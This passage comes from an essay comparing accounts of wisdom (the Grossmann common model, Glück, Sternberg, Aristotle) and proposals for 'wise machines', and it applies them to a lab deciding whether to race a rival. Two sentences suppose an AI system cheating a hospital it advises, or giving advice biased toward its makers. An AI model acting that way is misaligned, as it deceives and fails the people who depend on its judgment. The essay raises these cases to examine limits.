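She attributes the omission of emotion to the method, which kept only what most researchers agreed on. In an earlier survey, 30 experts scored 47 possible features of wisdom from 1 to 9. Empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, yet neither is a separate part of the common model. A consensus can shrink just because more people join the discussion. If five experts each propose four features but share only two, the consensus has two features, even though none of the five thinks those two are enough.

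Grossmann and his co-authors replied that perspective-taking already covers empathy and that metacognition covers the regulation of emotion. In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) objected that seeing how others view a situation doesn't show which view is appropriate. They also found that the moral part of the model had almost no content. A judge might balance interests by a principle of justice, a clan leader by loyalty to his clan and a trader by whatever bargain he can get, and all three would fit its wording. Among the model's own authors, Monika Ardelt wants more emphasis on compassionate love, Justin Brienza doubts that wisdom requires moral grounding at all, and Grossmann admits that the moral part is underspecified.

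A survey the following year found similar divisions in a wider group. Grossmann (2021), in *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey Analytical results*, reports that almost half of 135 scholars considered morality necessary for wisdom. The features they chose most often were open-mindedness, the pursuit of truth and humility about one's knowledge. Most of those who wrote about culture thought that wisdom depends on it. Only 43 of 152 respondents had heard of the common model, so the consensus may have been limited to the people who made it. The survey was only in English, and Grossmann warns that it doesn't represent the whole field.

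By 2026 the disagreement over what wisdom is had not narrowed much. Sternberg listed seven branches of wisdom, including knowledge, ethics and a sense of beauty. Glück defined wisdom by the problems it solves, which are complex, involve people with different values, and have no single best solution that anyone could derive by logic. Ferrari thought wisdom isn't a single kind of thing, and that calling someone wise marks them as worth admiring and imitating. His examples were Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha.

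Sternberg also says he knows of no general wisdom that resembles general intelligence, because being wise about a problem requires knowing a good deal about it. He learned this in his twenties, when he advised a graduate student to take the most prestigious job offer and the student turned out to be a misfit there. If he is right, the idea of a wisdom race has a problem. A society could be wise about marriage but foolish about AI, so it would have no single stock of wisdom to race against technology.

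Most philosophers who write about practical decisions start from Aristotle. As Kristjánsson and colleagues explain, he distinguished theoretical wisdom, which concerns unchanging truths, from practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, which concerns how to act. He also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. A clever person with a bad goal is unscrupulous. The practically wise person understands what a good life is, sees which virtues a situation calls for, decides between them when they conflict, and has emotions that respond to reasons.

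This fills the gap that the critics found in the common model, but only for someone who accepts, as Kristjánsson and colleagues do, that there is an objective truth about the good life. It also can't be reduced to a formula. Socrates offers a more modest account, in which he is wiser than others only because he doesn't think he knows what he doesn't know. Nearly everyone agrees on this part of wisdom, but a person can have it and still have no idea what to do.

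### Machines that reason wisely

If people can't become wise quickly enough, machines might help them. In 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the expert surveys, held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. The organisers feared that AI would create unfamiliar, high-stakes decisions faster than people could think them through. They used "wisdom" to mean roughly the kind of thinking that avoids large-scale errors. This definition is unusually practical, but people can often recognise a large-scale error only after making it.

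The entries proposed different ways to build such a machine. Rudolf Laine argued that much of wisdom is past experience condensed into judgments that a person can recall without working them out again, which is something language models do well. If so, a wise machine might be fairly easy to build, but its wisdom would be weakest in situations unlike any on record. Chris Leong discussed several ways to train AI advisers, including having them imitate people considered wise. That approach fits Ferrari's account and requires somebody to choose whom to imitate.

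Samuel Johnson and ten co-authors, including Bengio and Grossmann, proposed a more detailed plan in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024). They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly. Others are metacognitive and manage the first kind, for example by noticing that a rule of thumb doesn't fit the case or that someone else knows more. Johnson and his co-authors think AI systems are especially weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make them more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

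Suppose a hospital asks an AI system how to divide a scarce drug. A system with good metacognition might detect that its data come from richer patients, check who else has a stake, and refuse to give a confident answer. These habits are useful, and engineers could test for some of them. But they would also help a system trying to cheat the hospital, since a good swindler also considers other people's perspectives and knows the limits of his knowledge. The moral part of wisdom has to come from elsewhere, and the psychologists agreed least about that part.

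Glück writes that researchers who test people for wisdom would need a lot of it themselves to know the wise solution to a truly complex problem. Tests for a wise machine would have the same difficulty. Her own high-scoring answers suggest another, because a language model trained on the research literature could probably learn to produce answers like them. A high score would then show only that the model could produce answers that sound wise.

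### A rival that may not slow down

Suppose an American laboratory thinks its next model may be dangerous. It can slow down for a year to study the model, or continue at full speed because a Chinese laboratory may not slow down. Its directors have to choose this month, before anyone has signed a treaty. The table shows how much each account would help them.

| Account | What is wisdom? | How can people recognise it? | What does it add to the directors' choice? |
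|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom race | Whatever helps people manage technology | No measure | Advice to change the incentives, which they can't do this month |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more and were better | Unclear, since a good outcome may horrify people today | Little, because it assumes the facts they lack |
| Long Reflection | Undefined until people have reflected | Only afterwards, if at all | A reason to keep options open |
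| Bostrom's postponement | Left for successors to define | Left to successors | A reason to put the successors' competence first |
| Common model | Morally grounded metacognition | Tests of reasoning about set problems | A check on how they reason |
| Glück's account | Qualities needed for complex problems between people | Solutions that last and balance the interests involved | A reason to move in small steps |
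| Aristotle's practical wisdom | Good judgment about how to live | By the judgment of people who already have it | A trained eye, but no rule |
| Admired examples | What makes people worth imitating | By comparison with the examples | Different advice from different examples |
| Wise machines | Strategies for problems that analysis can't solve | Benchmarks, if researchers can agree on them | Possibly better estimates |

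Coherent extrapolated volition helps Fred because somebody else knows which box contains the diamond. It fails for the directors, who want to know what their rival will do, because telling them to choose as they would if they knew doesn't give them that information.

The Long Reflection is more useful to the directors, because they can compare their choices by the risk of closing off humanity's options for good. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk, and that slowing down gives the rival a 40% chance of winning the race. If a winning rival would close off those options 20% of the time, slowing down carries an 8% risk, and the directors should slow down. If the figure is 30%, the risk is 12%, and they should race. The directors could all accept the idea of the Long Reflection and still disagree about whether the figure is 20% or 30%.

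A director who has never asked how the choice looks from China, or who is sure of the rival's plans without evidence, isn't reasoning wisely by the standard of the common model. But two directors could both take the Chinese view seriously, admit their ignorance and try to balance everyone's interests, and still vote differently because one gives more weight to her own country's citizens. It is also uncertain whether the Chinese directors would accept this standard. Most respondents in Grossmann's survey thought wisdom depends on culture, but Glück says she has found no culture whose idea of wisdom opposes the broader models.

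Glück also observes that people usually reach wise solutions in small steps, repeatedly reviewing and renegotiating them. That suggests a third plan, in which the laboratory slows down for a month, tells the rival, lets inspectors in, and decides about the next month after seeing the response. This is the most useful advice for the directors in any of these accounts, but it works only if they can see whether the rival has slowed down and if a month's lead is small enough to risk.

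An AI adviser might improve the estimates of both risks, but the American laboratory would probably have built it. If it recommended racing, the directors couldn't easily tell whether the advice reflected good judgment or a bias towards its makers. The Chinese laboratory would have even less reason to trust it.
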